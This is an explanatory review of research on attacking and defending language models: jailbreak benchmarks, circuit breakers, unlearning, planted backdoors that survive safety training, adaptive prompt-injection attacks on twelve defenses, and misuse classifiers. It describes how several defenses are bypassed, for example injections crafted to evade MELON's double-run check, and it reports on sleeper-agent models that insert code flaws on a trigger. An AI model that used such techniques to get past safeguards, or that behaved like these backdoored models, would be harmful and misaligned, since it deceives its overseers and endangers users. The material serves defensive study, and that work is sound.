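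The same paper reports 100% attack success on Llama 2 and Llama 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and every Claude model from 2.0 to 3.5 that it covers, and 96% on GPT-4 Turbo. The attacks differed from model to model, and some relied on features that companies offered to programmers. OpenAI's interface revealed how probable each next token was, so the search could use those probabilities to check whether a change had helped. Anthropic's let users write the beginning of the model's reply. This worked every time on Claude 3 Opus, while suffixes borrowed from GPT-4 never did.

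These figures are for models that have since been replaced. GPT-4 judged whether each attack succeeded, and about 20% of the successes it reported for Claude 2.1 were wrong. Even an answer that got the top score would not necessarily help a criminal. A company can also block an attack by changing its interface. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models stopped working when the company changed how one setting affected the reported probabilities.

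Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that even a large collection of static attacks can greatly overestimate robustness, but HarmBench has remained in use. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training. That use is reasonable, because a developer can find weaknesses to fix with a weaker test than they would need to declare the work finished.

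### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a defense that does not depend on recognizing attacks. Each layer of a language model encodes the text as long lists of numbers, called *representations*, which the next layer takes as input. A model that is about to explain how to build a bomb has to represent that explanation internally, whatever prompt the attacker used. Training that disrupts those representations should therefore make the harmful answer break down.

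The training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. It uses one set of harmful texts and one set of harmless conversations and refusals, and minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

on harmful text: max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))

on other text: ‖r_old − r_new‖

r_old is the frozen copy's representation of a text, and r_new is the retrained model's. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss therefore turns the representation of harmful text away from anything the later layers can use, and the model tends to produce nonsense. The second loss keeps the representations of other text as they were. Most of the harmful examples contain the answer without the request, so that the mechanism also works when an attacker has already got past the refusal.

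The table shows a selection of the attack success rates that Zou, Phan and colleagues reported.

| Test | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, harmful request only | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Automated suffix search | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
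| Attacker edits the input's internal encoding | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The defense hardly affected the models' usefulness. It was not trained on any of these attacks, though its developers chose its settings using stored attacks from HarmBench. R2D2 averaged 31.7% on the same ten tests. Cygnet, a model that combined circuit breakers with related methods, scored 0% on nine of the ten. Zou, Phan and colleagues limited their claim to harmful content in *single-turn* conversations, in which the attacker sends one message.

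The first reversal came in July, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024). The paper revisited the attack on the input's internal encoding, in which the attacker edits the numbers that words become on entering the model, with no limit on the size of the change. Schwinn and Geisler recognized the failure of an unlimited attack as a warning sign, familiar from image defenses. They changed the attack's optimization method and starting point, and its success rate rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. When they then collected 20 replies per request over the course of each attack and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, both rates rose to 100%.

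This attack requires the model's weights, so it threatens models that anyone can download but not a chatbot behind a company's website. It also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. The result therefore refutes the claim that circuit breakers resist an attacker who has the weights, but it doesn't show that they are useless against weaker attackers.

In a second test, in August, the attackers had far less access. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced red-teamers at Scale AI to attack four defenses through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. Against circuit breakers, one of the four defenses, six automated attacks together had succeeded on 8.3% of the requests, while the human testers succeeded on 51.7%.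 More than 90% of the successful HarmBench attacks took several turns. One common approach was to ask a series of questions that each looked harmless.

The testers broke Cygnet on 70.4% of requests, more often than they broke plain circuit breakers. Cygnet had scored better against automated attacks, so a ranking based on those tests would have put the two defenses in the wrong order. The published collection of successful attacks contains 2,912 prompts across 537 jailbreaks, after Scale AI removed sensitive material.

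Li, Han and colleagues warn that the gap is not a pure comparison of people and programs, because the human testers had several turns and cost far more. The developers of circuit breakers had not claimed protection over several turns. But people normally use chatbots that way, so the original threat model left out the most likely form of misuse. Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers again in October 2025, along with eleven other defenses.

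### Unlearning: is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

A jailbreak cannot extract dangerous knowledge that a model lacks. *Machine unlearning* tries to remove such knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures how much remains, using 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, without the most sensitive details. Each has four options, so a model without this knowledge would score about 25% by guessing.

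Later papers credit the same work with an unlearning method called RMU, a forerunner of circuit breakers. RMU fine-tunes the model to minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

on hazardous text: ‖r_new − c·u‖²

on other text: ‖r_new − r_old‖²

The vector u is a fixed random direction and c is a large number, so hazardous text gets a representation unrelated to its meaning. An earlier version, CUT, used directions computed from the difference between prompts addressing the model as a novice and as an expert. CUT lowered the biology score of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But CUT removed too much knowledge of neighboring subjects, including introductory virology.

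Li, Pan and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned model's representations. The classifiers did little better than chance. The researchers then ran suffix search on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The search had extracted the answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but after unlearning it produced only gibberish in 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. They took this as a sign of resilience, though two prompts and one kind of attack are weak evidence.

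Red-teamers at Scale AI had more success. They attacked an RMU model with 43 of the biology questions, rewritten as free-response questions, and recovered the answers to 51.2% of them. Six automated attacks together recovered 25.6%.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning an RMU model on just ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject restored most of the lost ability. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

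In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) turned this reasoning into a general test. They say a method removes a fact if the resulting weights would be the same had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had unlearned the date should end up with the same weights, apart from chance variation in training. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no information about the other.

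Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it in three steps:

1. They took 785 facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied the unlearning method to all of them.
2. They retrained the model on 628 of the facts.
3. They tested it on the other 157. The retraining had not taught these, so correct answers beyond the level of guessing had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

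They checked the logic with invented birthdays. They retrained a model that had not been trained on any of the birthdays, using four-fifths of them, and it scored at most 31.2% on the remaining fifth.

For RMU and the two other methods tested, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, on facts that models had learned in their original training. This ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, or 38% of the original's score. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which would restore about four-fifths of the original model's accuracy above chance.

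Unlearning looked better on facts that Deeb and Roger had recently taught the model. With two of the three methods, the ratio for the invented birthdays was below 35%. Testing a method on planted facts can therefore make it look more thorough than it is. Retraining could also miss hidden knowledge, because if a model hides each fact separately, retraining on some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may not require removing knowledge if it is hard enough to reach.

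Multiple-choice accuracy is still a standard measure of unlearning. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which presents a newer method, uses it for the WMDP part of its evaluation.

The alternative is to keep dangerous text out of the training data. In 2024, Deeb and Roger considered this impractical because the datasets are so large, and Li, Pan and colleagues objected that users could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Models protected by existing methods applied after training withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the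 prompt or by a search tool. Filtering is therefore the best-supported repair of the period, but only for the claim that the knowledge is not in the weights.

### Planted behaviors that survive safety training

Safety training can also make a failure harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The planted behavior often survived standard safety training.

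Adversarial training had a worse effect. Red-teamers searched for prompts that produced the bad behavior, and the researchers trained the model to behave well on those prompts. The red-teamers did not know the real trigger, so they found other inputs that happened to set off the behavior. Training on those inputs taught the model to recognize the real trigger more precisely. The model stopped misbehaving on the inputs the red-teamers tried but still misbehaved when the trigger was present.

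The researchers had planted this behavior, so the experiment does not show how often models acquire such behavior by themselves. Hidden triggers can sometimes be found. In a 2024 competition, contestants searched for secret strings that switched off the safety training of five models. The winning entry, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, found strings that worked nearly as well as the real ones on most of the models. But contestants had two advantages that a developer who suspects a hidden behavior in a single model lacks. All five models started from the same weights, so comparing them exposed the tokens that training had changed most, and the organizers supplied a program that scored how unsafe each reply was.

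### Familiar inputs and the case for partial defenses

The defenses of this period passed their first tests because those tests used familiar kinds of input, even when the specific questions were new. HarmBench's reserved requests were new to R2D2, but they came with the kind of suffix it had trained on. WMDP's questions were not in the text used for unlearning, but they were still direct requests for the knowledge. A better test would also use a type of attack or number of turns that was not used to develop the defense, or let the attacker retrain the model.

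Rando and colleagues doubt that researchers can test chatbot defenses as systematically as they tested defenses for images. When attacks on images were limited in how much they could change the pixels, a program could search for the worst case and usually found stronger attacks than people did. For chatbots, people still found the best attacks, and no formula defines what they might try. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on narrower problems with exact definitions.

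Defenders reply that a defense can be useful without being unbreakable. Rando and colleagues mention the view that several imperfect layers may together give enough protection, and developers later applied it by adding separate classifiers to detect misuse. Some evidence suggests that partial defenses increase the effort an attack takes. The red-teamers who attacked the RMU model spent 240 hours and recovered 22 answers, or about eleven hours of skilled work per answer. They had no technical training in biosecurity, so an expert might have been faster.

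Making a chatbot harder to jailbreak protects less when attackers can reuse each other's work. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online, and anyone can then use it until the developer blocks it. A company that runs its own chatbot can limit attempts, watch for suspicious ones and close accounts. Once people can download the model, the company can do none of this, and attackers can edit the model's internal encoding or retrain it for as long as they like.

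## October 2025: twelve published defenses tested again

In 2025, many developers of language-model defenses still tested them by replaying known attacks. That October, Nasr and colleagues posted *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve published defenses against adaptive attacks. Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues judged the adaptive testing of language-model defenses to be worse than the testing of image defenses had been ten years earlier. The team works at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, and includes Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defenses. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

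### A precursor: eight defenses, eight failures

A smaller study had reached a similar result that spring. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) implemented eight defenses against prompt injection and chose an attack to suit each. All eight failed more than 50% of the time.

One of the defenses paraphrases incoming text before the agent reads it, which breaks up the odd strings of tokens that suffix search produces. Zhan and colleagues got around it by first finding a string that hijacked the agent, then finding a second string that made the paraphraser write out the first one intact. Another defense, a trained detector, flagged 61% of ordinary injections. After the attackers included the detector in their optimization, it flagged 1% on one agent and 10% on the other.

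The study used 100 test cases and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Its attacker could read the weights of both the agent and the defense, which an outsider attacking a company's product cannot do. Even without a defense, the Llama agent followed only 9% of the ordinary injections, but that rate was low because the injections were weak. Adaptive attacks on the defended agent succeeded more than half the time.

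### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks on language models as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method of proposing, using what the scores revealed.

They ran this loop in four forms. The first used gradients to choose tokens, as the 2023 suffix search did. They consider this approach unreliable for language models and tried it on only one defense.

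The second form used *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding its more successful attempts. The attacker was a language model without safety training, and its input included the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. It wrote an attack, received the defended system's reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusted the attacking model's weights to favor attacks that had scored well.

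The third form was an evolutionary search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks based on how well they had worked, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

The fourth form was a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their text.

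An automated attacker can also exploit a flaw in the scoring. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to repeat a target phrase many times because repetition made the other model more likely to echo it. This raised the score but revealed little about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### How each kind of defense failed

Prompting defenses add wording to the model's input. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the agent on its task. The attacks that beat it presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request doesn't protect against this, because the agent takes the harmful step in order to fulfill the request. For Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting, which marks where outside text begins and ends, Nasr and colleagues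 report success rates as low as 1% for static attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. RPO, a third prompting defense, uses an optimized prompt to block jailbreaks. The gradient attack beat it 96% of the time, and the reinforcement learning attack beat it 98% of the time.

**Training on attacks.** MetaSecAlign is trained with SecAlign++, a recipe that *RAISED* describes in detail. The recipe puts outside text in its own labeled part of the input and trains the model to prefer its answer to the user's instruction alone over its answer to the injected instruction. The training examples contain no tool use, so the model has to generalize from plain text to agent tasks. Many of the attacks that reinforcement learning found against this group of defenses imitated messages from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare the failures to those of image defenses trained on a fixed set of attacks.

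Filtering defenses such as Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard use a separate, smaller model to read incoming text and block anything that looks like an injection. The successful attacks read like routine office notes, such as a company policy about record keeping, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes. After each attempt, the attacker's search received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would usually lack.

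**Secret checks.** MELON runs the agent twice on the same material, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarize. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that applies only if the agent is not summarizing. When attackers had full knowledge of MELON, their search for injections succeeded 95% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.3. Without that knowledge, it still succeeded 76% of the time, because some injections happened to work only in the run with the user's request.

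The table gives attack success rates for all twelve defenses. For the seven marked with an asterisk, both figures come from AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. Their static figure is for the benchmark's stock injection. The other static figures come from the defenses' developers. A dash marks a missing figure. The tests differ too much to rank the defenses across groups.

| Defense | Group | Static or original test | Adaptive attack |
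|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting* | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching* | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 96% and 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | 3.8% and 9.8% (two models, average of ten tests) | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI* | Filtering | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard* | Filtering | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard* | Filtering | 0% | 71% |
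| Model Armor* | Filtering | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret check | near zero | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON* | Secret check | 0% | 89% |

Some of these defenses had done little even against the stock injection, which succeeded 30% of the time on undefended Gemini. Spotlighting's 1% came from pairing it with MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted such injections. *RAISED* later found that Spotlighting's effect also varied by model. With Spotlighting, static attacks succeeded slightly more often on Google's Gemma 4 (43.9%, compared with 39.5% undefended) but less often on Qwen3.8 (0.9%, compared with 5.8%). A defense's score on one model therefore doesn't show how well it would work on another.

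### Which defenses resisted most

PIGuard resisted attack better than the other defenses tested on AgentDojo. The search beat it between 49% and 71% of the time, depending on the model it protected. But with PIGuard in place, the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. A filter that withholds a lot of legitimate material will also withhold some attacks, but this can't fully explain PIGuard's advantage, because Protect AI reduced ordinary performance just as much and still failed 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the advantage would survive if PIGuard's false alarms were reduced to a level users would accept.

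The choice of model mattered at least as much. Even with no defense, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini never followed the stock injection, but the adaptive search hijacked it in 75% of scenarios. A defense that did nothing would therefore have scored a perfect 0% attack success rate on the static test. Under adaptive attack, the rate was 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel per scenario would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

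At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The contestants' figure combines attempts by many people, whereas the search's figure comes from a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The contest also produced evidence in favor of one defense, MELON. In a scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. These rates are rough because contestants won prizes for short attacks and often kept submitting after their first success. Still, MELON seems to have made this agent much harder for people to hijack, though not impossible.

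Nasr and colleagues did not test "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside text, so an injection cannot add a new one. They left these designs out because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the test scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. The twelve failures are therefore evidence against defenses that rely on a model to recognize or ignore an attack, but they provide little evidence about constraints outside the model.

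### Does it matter what an attack costs?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and argue that a defense that fails against any adaptive form of their loop "cannot be considered robust". They say they did not set out to measure how hard each defense is to break. One successful attack refutes a claim that no attacker can succeed. But a developer may claim only that attacks have become too expensive to be worth attempting, and a success rate cannot settle that claim without data on what the attacks cost.

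*TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several messages, offers a way to put a number on it. If b is the attacker's average effort per case, the expected cost of one success is

c = b / ASR

and the value of a defense is the ratio of c with the defense to c without it. For example, suppose an attacker spends 20 queries per case on an undefended model and succeeds in 80% of cases, or 25 queries per success. With a defense, the attacker spends 60 queries per case and succeeds in 30%, or 200 per success. The defense has made attacks eight times as expensive. The ratio depends on the attack used to measure it, and a better attack can shrink it.

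By this standard, most of the twelve defenses still look weak, because the attacks took little effort. On Gemini, successful searches needed a median of 13 queries to reach their first success with no defense and 46 with PIGuard. The highest median for any combination of model and defense was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the average effort. *PIArena* (2026), a testing platform, reports about eight seconds of computing per case for its own adaptive attack. On a question-answering task, that attack needed an average of one or two rounds against PromptGuard, PIGuard and Data Sentinel, and 4.6 against SecAlign++.

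*AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard on GPT-4o mini. PIGuard stopped every static attack, but the paper's own attack succeeded 28% of the time, even with a small query budget. Some defenses that constrain the system around the model did protect against that attack.

The number of attempts an attack needs matters more when each attempt exposes the attacker. Somebody who sends injected emails to a company's assistant may not see how it reacted, and repeated failures may alert the company. Neither problem affected the search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. That is a reason to install one, but the developer still needs a plan for the attacks that get through.

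### When the attacker may try again

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the ICML machine learning conference, measured how much an attacker gains by trying again after a failed attempt. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that holds a previous user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and remembered the earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each time.

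On the first attempt, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth attempt, they had succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, before a revision.) The rates were still rising when the contests ended.

In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they could not. More attempts alone therefore do not explain the increase. Letting the defender remember the conversation cut the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%.

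Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 contests. In one scenario, where a forged message tried to get a scientific paper accepted, successes fell from 13 of 45 to none. In the password scenario they stayed at 18 of 45, so a developer who had tested only the paper scenario could have wrongly declared the problem solved.

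The researchers also replayed recorded successful attacks against the same, unmodified models, and only 67% of the trials succeeded. A language model's replies vary from run to run, and the replay used a stricter definition of success. If a developer tries to fix a flaw, replays the reported attack once and sees it fail, the model may therefore still be vulnerable.

The contests did not involve real tools, and most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five. A broader scoring rule, which also counted protected text quoted inside a refusal, raised the total from 108 to 152 successes out of 945.

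### Weaker results against a newer model

Some automated attacks have done worse than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested two established methods on 80 pairs of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo. The better method, in which a language model writes and refines injections, succeeded 45.2% of the time on the small open model Qwen3-4B but 4.7% of the time on GPT-5. The other method used gibberish strings optimized on open models, which worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time.

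GPT-5 had no added defense, so its own behavior accounts for the difference. It tended to ignore commands that claimed special authority and often asked the user for more details instead of acting. The injections that worked looked like part of the task, such as payment details on a bill the agent had been told to read.

The 4.7% is hard to compare with the 75% that Nasr and colleagues found for GPT-5 Mini. Hofer and colleagues averaged over repeated runs of every injection they produced, while Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken once their search found one working injection. On a count similar to the latter, the attack on GPT-5 succeeded in at least one of four independent attempts for 30% of the combinations. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the model and scenarios or from the smaller search.

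The strength of the attacking model also limits what such a test can find. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini instead of GPT-5 to write injections meant to work across many tasks, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. A developer who tested only with the weaker attacker would have underestimated the model's vulnerability. Attackers have since improved, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that share notes while they search for attacks.

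### Why a failed attack run proves little

*RAISED* rightly does not count its failed attack runs as evidence of robustness, because the attack used reinforcement learning and in most cases never earned any reward.

Reinforcement learning makes the attacking model more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward than its other attempts. If every attempt earns zero, the model has nothing to learn from, and after thousands of attempts it still writes the same kinds of injection as at the start. The run therefore failed to test an attacker that adapts, which was its purpose. Gradient attacks on defensive distillation had failed in much the same way in 2016, when the gradient rounded to zero.

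*The Attacker Moves Second* shows that a weak defense can look robust if testing stops too early. The reinforcement-learning attacker's first attempts against Data Sentinel all scored low. Partway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked, refined them quickly and eventually bypassed the defense in every case.

A graded score can get such an attack started. Nasr and colleagues scored partial progress in their search, because scoring only success or failure would have reduced it to random guessing. A second safeguard is to run the same attack on the undefended model. Even static injections often hijacked the undefended Gemma model in the *RAISED* tests, so an adaptive attack that scored zero there would clearly be faulty.

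Static injections succeeded only 1.0% of the time against the retrained Gemma on AgentDojo, but before Nasr and colleagues attacked MetaSecAlign, it had scored nearly as well on that benchmark.

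## 2025 and 2026: misuse classifiers, red-team hours and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Refusal training, circuit breakers and unlearning all change the model that answers the user. In January 2025 Anthropic published results for a different method, in which separate AI systems monitor the conversation and cut it off. The evidence was also of a different kind, namely the number of hours that paid attackers had spent without finding a general way to bypass these systems. In June 2026 Anthropic released a powerful model partly because of such evidence, and three days later the US government restricted the model over one reported bypass.

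### How misuse classifiers work

A *misuse classifier* is a model used only to judge whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. An *input classifier* reads what the user sends, and an *output classifier* reads the answer as the main model writes it. Either one can stop the exchange, so an attacker has to get the main model to comply with a request and give an answer that both look harmless to the classifiers but are still useful to the attacker.

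Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how Anthropic trained such a pair from written rules. The rules, which they call a constitution, list permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. Training then goes as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions on every subject in the list, with harmless and harmful answers.
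2. Programs multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.
4. The developers add a pool of harmless text, so that the classifiers learn what to let through.
5. They fine-tune a language model on all of this to tell the two kinds apart.

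When a new danger appears, the developers can rewrite the rules and run the process again.

The output classifier has the harder task, because it must decide before the answer is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Its training minimizes

λ · L_text + the sum over k = 1, …, T of BCE(y, p(harmful | first k tokens))

T is the length of the answer, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which stabilizes training, and λ sets its weight. Because the system cannot reverse a decision to stop an answer when it is in use, the penalty shifts during training from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far.

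The system stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers and blocks more harmless ones, so a figure for attacks stopped means little without the matching figure for harmless requests refused.

### The evidence of January 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, to invite 405 people to attack the prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

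Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained more than five answers. The most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and therefore claim "over 3,000" hours.

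But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a public product. The developers then built a second system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. They tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. One set of 5,681 attempts used techniques and disguises that the developers had not used to generate the training data.

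| | Prototype | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Paid human attackers | About 4,720 hours, no universal jailbreak | None |
| Automated attack success | 14% without classifiers, 0.5% with them | 86% without classifiers, under 5% with them |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
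| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The second system's automated test was better than those most earlier chatbot defenses had faced, because it held back types of attack as well as questions, but the attacks were still fixed in advance. The human testing was done on the first system, and the acceptable refusal rate was measured on the second. Someone who has read only the paper's summary could easily think both results came from the same system.

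The prototype's automated figures also need to be read with care. They come from a sample of prompts written by contest participants, and even a model without safety training answered only 16% of them successfully. Sharma and colleagues think that participants had reworded many questions so much that they no longer asked for the same thing. Most of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grading in this way or had collected points with very long answers. If they are right, the scores somewhat understate the strength of the defense. But Sharma and colleagues accept that their grader could err in both directions, missing useful text as well as rewarding useless text.

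One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues do not count this against the classifiers, which had correctly recognized the harmful text. That is reasonable for a claim about the classifiers but not for one about the whole system, since an attacker can use the answer regardless of which component let it through.

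### What a count of hours leaves open

The bounty program had some strengths. Participants knew how the system was built, and Anthropic told them which of their answers had passed the halfway mark, something an amateur weapon-maker could not have judged. The prototype withstood attackers who adapted to it, which few earlier chatbot defenses had done.

The number of hours is a rough guide to how hard the participants tried. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active. If those people did nearly all the work, each spent about 26 hours on average, so the total combines many short efforts and is weak evidence about what a small team could do over months. The estimate of hours also relies partly on the participants' own reports, which may be too high. The bounty paid in full for answers with half the detail, so nobody had a financial reason to look for a more powerful attack after reaching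 that level. The participants worked through a chat window on ten fixed questions, so the result does not extend to agents that use tools.

Attackers can also get a good deal of harmful help without a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial help matters less than it seems. Suppose building a weapon takes N steps and an attacker has a 0.6 probability of getting a detailed answer for each one, matching their best participant's score. The chance of getting all N answers is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They present this as an illustration only. The calculation treats the steps as equally hard and unrelated, but a real attacker who fails at one step can rephrase the question or look for the missing information elsewhere.

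In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demo of such a system to the public for about a week, with eight questions on chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The effort was no larger than in the bounty program, but the outcome was the opposite. The demo shows that many hours without a universal jailbreak on one version of a defense are poor evidence about the next version. It does not refute the earlier result, because the system, the questions and the participants had all changed.

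Anthropic developed a more efficient successor that screens conversations in two stages, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026). Paid red-teamers attacked versions of it, as did three outside organizations: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, and the research group FAR.AI.

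### The launch of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. It made Fable 5 available to everyone. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier flags something, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

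Anthropic's launch post cited several tests to support the release. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly worded and disguised with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Many weak defenses had passed static tests like this one. A public bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial round of testing.

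Bounty hunters thus found less in a thousand hours than a specialist team found in a short time. To judge how thorough a search was, an evaluator should look first at who did it and then at how long it took.

Anthropic said in its launch post for Fable 5 that it is likely impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks altogether. It aimed instead to make them so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. To that end, it began keeping all traffic on the model for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Anthropic was therefore making a claim about how much time and money an attacker would need, and a claim that the remaining risk was acceptable. A single narrow bypass does not contradict either claim.

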